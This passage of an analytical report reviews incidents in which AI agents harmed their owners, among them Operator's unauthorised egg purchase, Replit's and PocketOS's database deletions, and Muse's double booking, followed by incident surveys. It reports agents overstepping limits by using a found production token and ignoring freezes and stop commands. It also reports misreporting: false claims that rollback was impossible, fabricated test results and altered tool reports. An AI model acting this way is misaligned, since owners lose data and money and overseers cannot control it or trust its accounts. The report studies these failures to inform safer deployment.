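Pash had paid nothing for the original tokens. If he had sold them all that afternoon, he would have faced the same market and probably made about $40,000 too. Selling slowly might have brought in far more, or very little if people had lost interest.

Blockchain transfers are irreversible, and Sikder found no indication that anyone had reversed this one. The wallet still recovered, because it earned a fee on every LOBSTAR trade and the mistake attracted many traders. By the end of the day it held more than $300,000, according to Pash. This outcome is hard to compare with what the agent's authorised actions would have produced, because without the mistake the wallet would have kept its tokens but missed much of the publicity that brought in the fees.

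The publicity also gave Pash a possible motive for staging the incident, and SolanaFloor reports that some traders suspected a stunt. Anyone can check the transfer and the sale on the blockchain, but it doesn't record why the agent sent the tokens. Pash's post does not include a log of the agent's commands, which could show whether the agent copied the amount from its balance or calculated it.

### The ledger agent

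At the financial firm whose agent ran up a $50,000 cloud bill, the corrupted ledger entry was a null value, a marker that normally means a field is empty. Churchill says the agent called a formatting tool to handle the record, but the tool failed. The agent then tried to correct the record over and over, making more paid calls with each attempt.

The agent made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, or over four a second, at an average of about $3.30 each. A language model often takes several seconds to answer, so the agent was presumably sending many calls at once. Churchill does not explain why the calls were so expensive.

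The agent's response to the bad input did the damage. Churchill argues that the agent should have *failed closed*, meaning stopped after an unexpected error and passed the problem to a person. The authority link also failed, because no spending cap stopped the calls and the agent could write directly to the firm's billing databases, so it disrupted live transactions as well. In Churchill's view, the agent's task required it to read the ledger and at most propose corrections. Security engineers call the principle of giving an agent only the access its task requires *least privilege*.

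Churchill mentions no refund. The firm had used the services it was billed for, even if to no benefit, so a refund would probably have depended on the provider's goodwill. The cost of the disrupted transactions is unknown.

The case is hard to verify, partly because the firm is anonymous and outsiders cannot ask it what happened. The March 2026 edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* does not include the case. It comes from a later edition, which *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered that September. Mandiant sells security consulting, and its March edition ends by inviting readers to hire its consultants. Churchill's company runs AI agents, and his article also describes the company's own safeguards. Neither Mandiant nor Churchill has an obvious reason to invent the incident, but both benefit from a memorable example of what happens without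 such safeguards.

### A dozen eggs for $31.43

Early in 2025, technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an AI agent that used its own web browser, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator bought him a dozen eggs for $31.43, as he recounts in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025).

Fowler had asked Operator only for information, but each step of the search brought it closer to a purchase. To look up delivery prices, it needed his address and access to his grocery service accounts. Those accounts had his credit cards saved in them, which he did not think about at the time. Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to the basket to see the final price. Operator then switched to another service, Instacart, and Fowler walked away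 from his computer.

Shopping sites often show the full price only at checkout, where the button that places the order also appears. An agent looking for the full price therefore ends up one click from buying. A person would see that click as a different kind of act from the earlier ones, but Operator's browser processed it like any other click.

OpenAI's Operator was supposed to ask the user to confirm any purchase, but it did not ask Fowler. OpenAI admitted the mistake and said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". This suggests that the confirmation depended on the model recognising when to ask. If separate software had blocked every payment until the user agreed, the model's failure to ask would not have let the order through.

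Operator's failure was therefore that it bought the eggs without authority. Its choice of eggs may have been defensible. They cost $13.19, and fees and a tip added $18.24, but the cheaper eggs on Mercato would have required a $20 order. Deleting the duplicate invoice in Sage's experiment may also have been defensible, but in both cases the agent should have asked first.

In another test, Fowler asked Operator to find him a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one for $13 a month. The website was offering a plan for $13 less than the $68 he was paying, but Operator had missed the minus sign. Fowler noticed the error because he checked the page himself, so he lost no money. If Operator had switched his plan without asking for confirmation, he would have discovered the mistake on his next bill.

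Fowler learned about the eggs from an alert on his phone. Operator reported the purchase afterwards, but gave the total as $19.68. The eggs arrived, and he does not mention asking for a refund. He might have struggled to get one from his bank. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, said in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that banks hold customers responsible once they have authorised an AI to act for them. The November 2026 article names American Express as the only card provider that protects customers against mistaken purchases by AI.

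Fowler's case is the best supported of the three because he saw the charge himself and the company that made the agent accepted fault.

### Bookings by Meta's Muse

Similar errors were still occurring in September 2026, when a reporter asked Muse, Meta's new personal agent, to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in California. The reporter described the result in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*, and the details here come from a summary, Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026). Muse displayed a payment failure message, although the payment had gone through. After the reporter sent a screenshot of the charge, Muse produced a confirmation number, but it had booked the same stay twice. Hotel staff cancelled one booking, which saved the reporter a further $408 plus taxes and fees.

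Muse most likely tried again after receiving a false report that the first booking had failed. Payment companies let the sender attach a unique reference to each payment, so that repeating a request with the same reference does not charge the card again. This does not prevent a double charge if the agent starts a new booking, which would normally get a new reference.

In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal complaints by Meta employees, including some about made-up information on purchases. One employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission (Reuters, quoted in Waldvogel, 2026). As with Operator, the agent acted without authority, but the booking terms made the money harder to recover. PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) also covered the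 complaint. According to Constantin's *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (2026), Meta called the problems "isolated incidents". The complaints carry some weight because employees have little to gain from discrediting their employer's product and were writing for colleagues rather than the public.

It can also be unclear what the owner had permitted. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Matt Robb used Muse to handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup, and Robb did not realise that anyone was coming. Meta was investigating whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on authority Robb had already given it. Someone who asks an agent to "handle" a sale could reasonably expect it to find a buyer but check with them before inviting the buyer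 to their home.

### The limits of case reports

None of these accounts includes a full log of what the agent did. Fowler could reconstruct only some of Operator's steps and writes that it bought the eggs "for unclear reasons". An agent's own explanation is a poor substitute, since Operator gave the wrong total for its purchase and Muse reported that a payment had failed when it had succeeded.

Wide coverage can make a case look better supported than it is. NZ Herald reprinted Fowler's article and the AI Incident Database holds a copy, but he is the only witness in all three. Sikder's report on Lobstar Wilde cites the news site PANews, which cites another site, The Block. According to Le Fil IA, AI agents write its summaries and no human reads them before publication. Errors can easily enter along such a chain, and the OECD's "misread request" may be one.

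Descriptions of agents can also obscure what went wrong. Pash calls Lobstar Wilde "he" and writes that it "forgot" about its tokens and laughed at its mistake, which makes the loss sound like a personal lapse. Put more plainly, Pash gave a program unlimited use of a wallet, and nothing required it to check the balance before spending.

Cases also become public partly because they make good stories. Lobstar Wilde had thousands of followers when it gave its tokens away, and its post about the mistake got about 600,000 views. The egg purchase became news because a columnist was testing the agent that made it. A firm whose agent pays a supplier twice and recovers the money a week later has little reason to disclose the error.

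## AI agents that damaged their owners' systems

Coding agents write software and run commands on the machines that host it, and the credentials that let them build a system usually let them delete it too. Engineers therefore try to keep *production*, the live system that customers use, separate from *staging* or development copies, which they can break and rebuild freely. In the best-known cases of damage by coding agents, either nobody had separated the two or the agent had access to both.

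### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a platform whose AI agent builds and runs software from requests in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was using it to build an app. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's live database after nine days and more than 100 hours of work. The database held records on 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies.

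Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the live system. He had repeated this to the agent many times, eleven of them in capital letters. But Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so it existed only as text in the conversation. Replit also gave each app a single database for both testing and live use, though SaaStr says it didn't know this. When some queries to that database came back empty, the agent ran commands that wiped it.

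Lemkin posted about the loss on X on 18 July. The agent had told him it had "destroyed all database versions" and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. Both statements were wrong. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes, and Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data.

SaaStr calls the false answer a deception, but says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so a confident guess would explain the answer just as well. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page reports that the agent also fabricated test results and produced fake data, which missing documentation explains less well.

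On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, NDTV reported. According to SaaStr, within 72 hours of the incident he had announced separate development and live databases, with the agent limited to the development database by default. He also announced a one-click restore and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. SaaStr thinks the separation would have prevented the deletion, but doubts that the planning mode can enforce a freeze.

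The lasting loss was therefore small, but it could have been much larger if Lemkin had believed the agent's claim that nothing was recoverable. He told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim next time.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. The main account of the incident is a post on X by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

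| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | A Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production data and its backups in about nine seconds |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X |
| Saturday 25 April | Customers arrived at rental desks that had no record of their bookings, and Crane helped the firms rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails |
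| Saturday, more than 30 hours after the deletion | Crane published his post, with PocketOS running on a three-month-old backup |
| Sunday 26 April | Cooper got in touch with Crane, and Railway restored the data within 30 minutes |
| Tuesday 28 April | Railway published its explanation |

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane, writing on Saturday, said it happened "yesterday afternoon", and he also placed it one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. Leib (2026) implies it happened on Saturday, calling Sunday "the day after the initial incident" in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

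Many reports, including OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, mention a "30-hour outage", which is also slightly inaccurate. Crane had been waiting 30 hours for an answer from Railway when he wrote. His customers were already working again by then, but without three months of data, which came back about two days after the deletion. Crane does not say how long the complete outage lasted.

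The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that its login details did not match the ones the system expected. It decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, the storage that holds a database. For that it needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, which held production data.

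PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and Crane says Railway never warned him that it could also delete volumes. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the token had the widest access possible and that the process for creating one did not make the choice of access level clear. But Crane writes that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful, while Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, limited to a single workspace, project or environment.

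Both may be right, because Railway mainly limits where a token works, while Crane wanted limits on what a token can do. A token restricted to the production environment would still have worked for managing web addresses there, and could presumably still have deleted the production volume.

Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the older interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Cooper told Crane that what happened "1000% shouldn't be possible", but Railway's staff already knew about this difference. In a thread on the company's support forum, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April. An employee replied that deletion through this interface was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway has since added the same delay to the older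 interface.

The backups seemed to be gone because Railway kept a customer's volume backups with the volume, and its documentation said that wiping a volume deletes them. But Railway also kept separate "disaster backups" off-site, and it restored PocketOS from its backups. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data again. Crane confirmed the recovery, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as recovered "apparently in full". Earlier reports that months of data were lost for good are out of date.

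The restoration took half an hour once Cooper and Crane were in contact, so most of PocketOS's two-day delay was spent finding out that recovery was possible. Railway's own interface had shown Crane's backups as unavailable. Lemkin had a similar problem when his agent wrongly told him that no backup would work.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In July 2025, Amazon launched Kiro, an AI coding agent that it sells and also uses internally. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, managers set a goal for 80% of employees to use it weekly. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, let Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. An outage followed, which the Financial Times first reported on 20 February 2026, citing unnamed sources. Amazon almost immediately published a rebuttal that GeekWire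 called unusually pointed.

| | Press account | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error, in the form of a misconfigured role |
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Review | Nobody had to review the change beforehand | Amazon added mandatory peer review for production access afterwards |
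| Other cases | At least one more outage involving AI tools | The claim of a second event is "entirely false" |

The press column combines Reuters' summary of the report, published in The Standard, with The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Wang and colleagues add that the outage was in mainland China and that Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug.

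Apart from the second outage, the two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and it calls the interruption brief without giving a duration. A misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions, would explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment but not why it did so. Amazon's account of the damage is specific and plausible. The service was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS, and losing it for 13 hours would inconvenience most of them without stopping their own systems.

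The accounts of the missing review are harder to reconcile. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro "bypassed" a required two-person sign-off, whereas The Decoder says that no mandatory peer review existed. Perhaps AWS required sign-off for engineers' own changes but not for changes made by an agent acting with an engineer's role, in which case Kiro would not have had to evade anything. OODA Loop's *Multiple AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee who told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI work "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

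Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a commercial interest in whether the tool was at fault. A similar dispute followed in March over outages of its shopping site. An internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it, according to CNBC reporting cited by Nolan (2026) in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*. Amazon replied that only one of those incidents had involved AI tools and that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its claims. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, wrote that the company's communications had shifted from "informing" to "coping". Neither side has published the logs needed to establish what happened in December.

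### An inbox, a home directory and a course site

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* notes that the owner of the deleted inbox mentioned earlier was an alignment director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Her job was to make AI systems do what people intend. She believed that a conversation summary had dropped her instruction to wait. Her agent, like Lobstar Wilde, ran on OpenClaw, whose summaries can omit any rule that exists only in the conversation. The agent then still has permission to delete emails but no longer has the instruction to ask first. A setting in the email account that blocked deletion would have stayed in place after the summary.

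In July 2026 the developer Joey Kudish reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, had finished his task correctly and then begun a clean-up he had not requested. It gave an incorrect or incomplete path to a subagent, a second agent handling part of the work, which started deleting files from his home directory, where his personal files were stored. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Kudish recovered them from backups. An investor, Matt Shumer, lost nearly everything on his Mac in a similar incident. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex coding team, explained the usual cause in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The model tries to change HOME, the variable that stores the home directory's location, to point to a temporary folder, but makes a mistake and deletes the real home directory. Most cases occurred when users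 had given the agent full access and turned off both the sandbox, which confines it to certain files, and an automatic review of risky actions.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the data-science course community DataTalks.Club, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website when the agent began to destroy the live site, including a database with years of course data. Nolan, who reported the case in March 2026, traces it to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which meant the automation could not correctly tell real systems from duplicates that were safe to remove. Grigorev restored the data with help from AWS support. He blamed himself for having "over-relied on the AI agent" and for letting it make the changes from start to finish, which removed the checks that should have stopped the deletion.

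### Deletion as a repair

In several of these cases the agent deleted something to get past an obstacle, such as a credential mismatch for the PocketOS agent or a bug for Kiro. Ticong describes another example from OpenAI's own testing of GPT-5.6. A user had approved the removal of three named virtual machines, which are simulated computers. The agent could not find them, so it picked three others, stopped the programs running on them and force-deleted the workspaces.

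Deleting and rebuilding is often a sensible repair. Engineers do it all the time with test systems because making a fresh copy is quicker than finding the fault. An agent that has learned from such work will tend to suggest the same repair, which may well be correct in staging. The PocketOS agent's command would have done little harm if the volume had held only test data. These agents lacked reliable information about whether they were working on a disposable copy, and none of them checked with a person.

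The owners had mostly relied on written instructions to prevent such damage. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, the Meta director had asked her agent to wait, and PocketOS had put safety rules in its project settings. Techzine concludes from the PocketOS case that rules in prompts do not work as enforceable controls. Crane cites another Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", after which the agent acknowledged the instruction and ran more commands. Instructions probably still prevent many bad actions, which go unreported because nothing happened. But they only make an action less likely, so the reliable way to prevent it is to withhold the permission the agent would need.

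In each case the agent's access went well beyond its task. The PocketOS token is the clearest example, since a staging job did not need a credential that worked in production. Nobody had deliberately given the agent that token, but it was in a file the agent could read. An owner assessing what an agent can do therefore has to count every credential it can reach, including those left over from other work.

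Recovery depended on having a copy of the data that the agent's credentials could not reach. PocketOS lost its ordinary backups along with its data because they were part of the same volume, but Railway's off-site copies survived. Lemkin, Kudish and Grigorev also recovered their data. In the collection of file incidents described earlier, 40% of cases were unrecoverable. The cases here may have turned out better because they became famous and vendors had strong reasons to help. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within a week, and a small customer with no audience might wait longer to hear from a vendor's chief executive.

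### What an agent's confession is worth

When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed instead of verifying and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this as "the agent on the record, in writing". The Replit agent also wrote of "a catastrophic failure on my part". News reports widely quoted both statements, and readers could easily mistake them for a witness's admission.

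A language model generates a confession as it does any other text, by repeatedly adding a likely next piece to the text it already has. When Crane asked his question, that text presumably included the rules, the deletion command and a question implying that something had gone wrong. An apology that lists broken rules is a likely continuation, whether or not the model's handling of those rules caused the deletion. The model can report which command the agent sent because the command is in the conversation. It has no record of the calculation that selected the command, apart from any reasoning the agent wrote down beforehand, so its account of motive is a reconstruction.

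The agents' confessions show signs of being unreliable. The PocketOS agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not cover what the agent had done. The Replit agent wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although SaaStr dates the project to nine days. It also said it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when Lemkin asked for a score, rated the catastrophe at 95 out of 100, as Tom's Hardware reported. A person might write "panicked" in an apology, but the word does not identify anything an engineer could look for in the software.

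An agent can wrongly report that it caused damage. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (2026) reported that Railway's own agent said it had erased a volume and advised restoring a backup. The reply on the forum pointed out that the user's screenshots showed both the deletion and the replacement as "Discarded", so the platform had never applied them. That reply also came from a bot, but the user could check the status display it relied on.

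The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* told readers to take the details "with a grain of salt", since the chatbot had supplied some of them. *Verifiable Agent Insurance* applies the same caution to insurance claims and warns that logs also need protection. A log is good evidence only if the agent could not write to it. The paper cites an investigation of a different incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Agents had altered what their tools reported in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators reviewed.

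An agent's explanation can still be a useful lead. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. In an exchange quoted by Willison (2025), Claude examined the log and pointed to a deletion command that listed three project folders followed by "~/", the shorthand for the home directory. Anyone who knows the notation can see that this command would delete the home directory, but the log doesn't show why the agent added those two characters. To find out, an engineer would have to rerun the task many times, changing one condition at a time, and see when the error appeared.

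### Model error or access failure

Amazon argues that the Kiro outage could have happened with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". Security companies said much the same about PocketOS. Darren Guccione, head of the password-management firm Keeper Security, called that incident "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy" in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*. He based this partly on the confession the agent generated, which Crane had used to show that the agent ignored its safety rules.

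The access explanation has considerable merit. Railway's interface would have carried out the same command from any program that had the token, so a script with the wrong volume number could have caused the same loss. The customer who lost a volume on 13 April had already shown how dangerous the interface was, whether a person or a program sent that command. The official findings on Knight Capital describe a similar weakness in a system with no language model, where nothing could stop the orders at the last point before they reached the market.

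But an ordinary script would probably not have reached the deletion. A script that meets a credential mismatch normally stops with an error rather than searching unrelated files for another credential and using it for a purpose nobody had planned. Railway's permissions had been tolerable partly because the programs using them did only what someone had written them to do. Access settings that are adequate for such programs can be inadequate for an agent that looks for ways around a problem. Abdelwahab more or less concedes this when he writes that agents are stretching the assumptions behind the interface.

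The choice of model also matters when access stays the same. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 slightly less reliable than GPT-5.5 at leaving protected user data alone, and warned in its documentation that the new model could treat actions as permitted unless someone had explicitly prohibited them. OpenAI did not put all the blame on users who had turned off the protections. According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, Sottiaux said the deletions were undesirable even in that mode.

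How often an agent attempts something harmful is a separate question from how much harm an attempt can do. If an agent attempts a ruinous deletion once in 100,000 tasks and a firm runs 1,000 tasks a day, the firm can expect an attempt about every 100 days. A model that errs half as often would stretch this to 200 days. Removing the permission to delete would block every attempt, unless the agent found another credential that allowed it. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude from 695 incidents that what a person can stop or undo depends on how the agent is deployed, not only on the model.

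Both explanations are correct for PocketOS, because the loss required an agent that would try the deletion and a token that would permit it. Responsibility is spread more widely than either Crane or Railway first suggested. Railway offered instant deletion through an interface it was promoting to users of AI agents. PocketOS left a powerful token where an agent could read it and had no recent backup elsewhere. Cursor supplied the agent and Anthropic the model, and Tom's Hardware had found no public statement from either company when it reported the recovery. The user in the Replit case had less control, because the platform kept test and live data in one database and offered no real code freeze.

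Most of those who explained what went wrong had something to sell or defend. Guccione's firm sells access controls, Railway wanted to keep its customers, and Crane had already consulted lawyers when he wrote his post. Amazon is in the most awkward position because it supplied both the agent, Kiro, and the system that Kiro deleted. Blaming the role's settings protected Kiro's reputation, but Amazon was responsible for those settings too.

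## Incident collections and surveys

The cases described so far became public one at a time, often because the owner was well known or angry enough to publish. Several groups have tried to get a wider view by collecting hundreds of public reports or by surveying firms.

### How Wang and colleagues built their collection

The most carefully documented collection is Wang and colleagues', with 695 incidents. On 17 June 2026 they copied all 3,754 records from two public repositories, 2,249 from the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy repository (AIAAIC) and 1,505 from the AI Incident Database. Both repositories catalogue publicly reported cases and link to the press coverage.

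Many relevant records do not have "agent" in their titles, so the researchers searched in three ways. They checked more than 400 product names, judged 98 of the products to be agents, and retrieved every incident involving those 98. They also retrieved records that the repositories had tagged "agentic" and records with "agent" or "bot" in the title. They found 979 records, or 950 after removing duplicates.

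They then checked each record against its linked press reports and excluded 255. In 135 of these the subject was not a deployed agent, in 52 the agent had caused no actual failure or harm, and in 68 the harm had not arisen between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

Two of the researchers screened the same 50 records separately, and later coded the same 139 incidents separately for type of failure and level of autonomy. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two people would reach by luck:

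κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement and they agree on 90%, kappa is 0.8. Kappa was 0.85 for screening, 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the types of failure, so another careful reader would probably sort the reports in much the same way. Kappa does not measure whether the reports are accurate. For example, the collection describes Amazon's Kiro as bypassing a two-person sign-off, but according to another press account, that sign-off did not exist.

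The researchers sorted the incidents into two autonomy bands. In the low band (453 incidents), a person took part in each contribution the agent made. In the high band (242), the agent took the lead, and people only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed the results.

Most of the 695 incidents are not self-inflicted. The low band includes chatbots that insulted their users and a voice assistant that played loud music at 2 a.m. The high band is much more similar to the cases of emptied wallets and deleted databases, but it also includes attacks, such as the theft from the crypto agent AIXBT, and incidents that harmed only outsiders.

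### What went wrong at each level of autonomy

To sort the incidents, the researchers described what had gone wrong in a random 200 of them, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups more than sixteen times, ending with 12 "failure modes". One incident can involve several modes. Five of the modes are especially relevant to an agent's principal. The percentages below are the published counts divided by the size of each band.

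| Failure mode | What it means | All | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | The agent did more, or reached further, than the user had asked | 261 | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Insufficient control | The user could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| No timely intervention | The problem was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop the action | 60 | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
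| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose spread to others | 44 | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| No effective repair | Those affected could not undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

Boundary violation is the most common of the 12 modes. It appears in the same share of both autonomy bands, although its raw count is higher in the low band. A lack of time to intervene is much more concentrated in the high band, as one would expect when an agent can delete a database in nine seconds. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of these differences, because the counts depend on which failures became public.

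The main result is that all 12 modes appear at both levels of autonomy. A failure's form, reach and reversibility vary with autonomy. In a low-autonomy case, a student asked an image tool to make her portrait look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes, but she could throw the picture away. In a high-autonomy case of the same mode, Operator bought eggs and charged a real card.

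What has to be repaired also changes when an AI system takes actions instead of only producing text. Microsoft's Copilot falsely accused a journalist of crimes, and the accusation stayed removed for only three days, but the error was still a piece of text. Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. The effects can also reach people who never used the agent. While testing what it could do with a gym's booking system, one agent removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place.

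In several high-autonomy cases, the agents continued after their operators had noticed the problem. An Australian telecommunications firm's incident-management bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it. The Meta director whose agent deleted her emails repeatedly sent it stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had deleted more than 200 emails.

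The researchers acknowledge that their method partly explains why all 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy. About two-thirds of the incidents were low-autonomy, and the researchers kept revising the definitions until they fitted both levels. A category broad enough to cover both a retouched portrait and a carton of eggs will tend to appear at both. The finding about reach and reversibility depends less on how they drew the categories, and is more useful to a firm deciding what an agent may do.

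The comparison between the bands has other weaknesses. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones are mostly recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products. The high band also combines users who approved a plan before the agent carried it out with users who saw only a summary afterwards. Press reports rarely give enough detail to separate these two groups, so it is hard to tell which arrangement is safer.

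### Incidents the search missed

The three searches left 2,775 records untouched. To estimate how many relevant incidents these contained, Wang and colleagues screened a random sample of 280 and found 23 that belonged in the collection. Scaling up gives:

23 ÷ 280 ≈ 8.2%, and 8.2% of 2,775 ≈ 228 missed incidents

The two repositories would then hold about 923 relevant incidents, of which the search found roughly three-quarters. Because the sample is fairly small, the search could plausibly have missed between about 140 and 320 incidents.

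The estimate could be slightly too high because the researchers had not removed duplicates from the 2,775 records. Duplicates may also have inflated the 695. Among records with "agent" in the title, the researchers found 30 distinct incidents, six of which appeared in both repositories, but they found only 29 duplicates among all 979 records from the search. Incidents with "agent" in the title may have been more famous, or the researchers may have missed some pairs because the repositories described the same event differently.

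The calculation corrects for records in the two repositories that the search terms missed, but not for incidents that neither repository recorded, such as a deletion that a firm quickly reversed from a backup and never mentioned. It also does not estimate how many of the missed incidents involved high autonomy. All 23 fitted one of the 12 modes, which is some evidence that the researchers had not overlooked a common type of failure.

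### Cyera's collection

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) looked specifically for harm to organisations that use AI. They work for Cyera, a data-security company that sells controls for AI agents. They gathered 7,246 records from September 2023 to May 2026, using the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and online discussions of failures. They sorted the records with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed the results by hand. They counted 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker.

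Those 188 come close to being self-inflicted incidents, although Halamish and Tokarev do not require that the action exceeded what the organisation had authorised. Elsewhere in the article they use a different criterion, describing the 188 as cases that involved production environments. Their three categories contain 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of "real-world damage", a total of 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. They do not explain the difference or give any measure of agreement between reviewers.

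The 137 damage cases consist of 65 deletions, 30 service or physical disruptions, 23 cases of silently corrupted records or results, and 19 financial losses. Deletions outnumber financial losses by more than three to one, which may partly reflect who reports problems in public. Several of the article's examples are complaints that developers posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code, whereas accounts departments don't usually publish their mistakes.

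Some of the cases are doubtful. Three of the financial losses are $47,000 bills, each from an agent stuck in a loop. Halamish and Tokarev treat them as separate incidents, but the identical sums suggest that at least two may be versions of the same story. They also include a trading agent that lost 62% of its capital in 17 days, which could be an ordinary trading loss. Their article, published on 28 May, still says that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Railway had restored it a month earlier.

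Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to the spread of coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, which seems likely. Growing press interest in such cases would also have raised the count.

### Surveys of firms

Surveys can reach firms that never made an incident public. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online. The CSA's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) found that 65% of respondents reported at least one incident related to AI agents in the past year. Token Security, which sells software for controlling agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, and CSA staff analysed the answers.

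*Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026), an article for Token Security, gives the fullest description of what counted: a security incident "involving an AI agent or autonomous workflow". An agent can be involved in an incident without causing it, so the 65% may include attacks. The word "security" might also lead respondents to leave out a duplicate payment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* made the stronger claim that incidents occurred "because of the use of AI agents".

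The figures for consequences are also easy to misread. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* makes clear that they are shares of the organisations that reported an incident, of which 61% had data exposed, 43% had operations disrupted and 35% lost money. Simko writes that "one in three enterprises" reported financial losses, but only 65% of the sample reported an incident, so the share of the whole sample is about 23%. Token Security's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) presents the 61% as a share of incidents, although a firm with ten incidents may have had data exposed in only one.

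The survey answer closest to a self-inflicted incident was "incorrect or unintended actions inside business processes", which Simko reports for 41% of the affected organisations, or about 27% of the sample.

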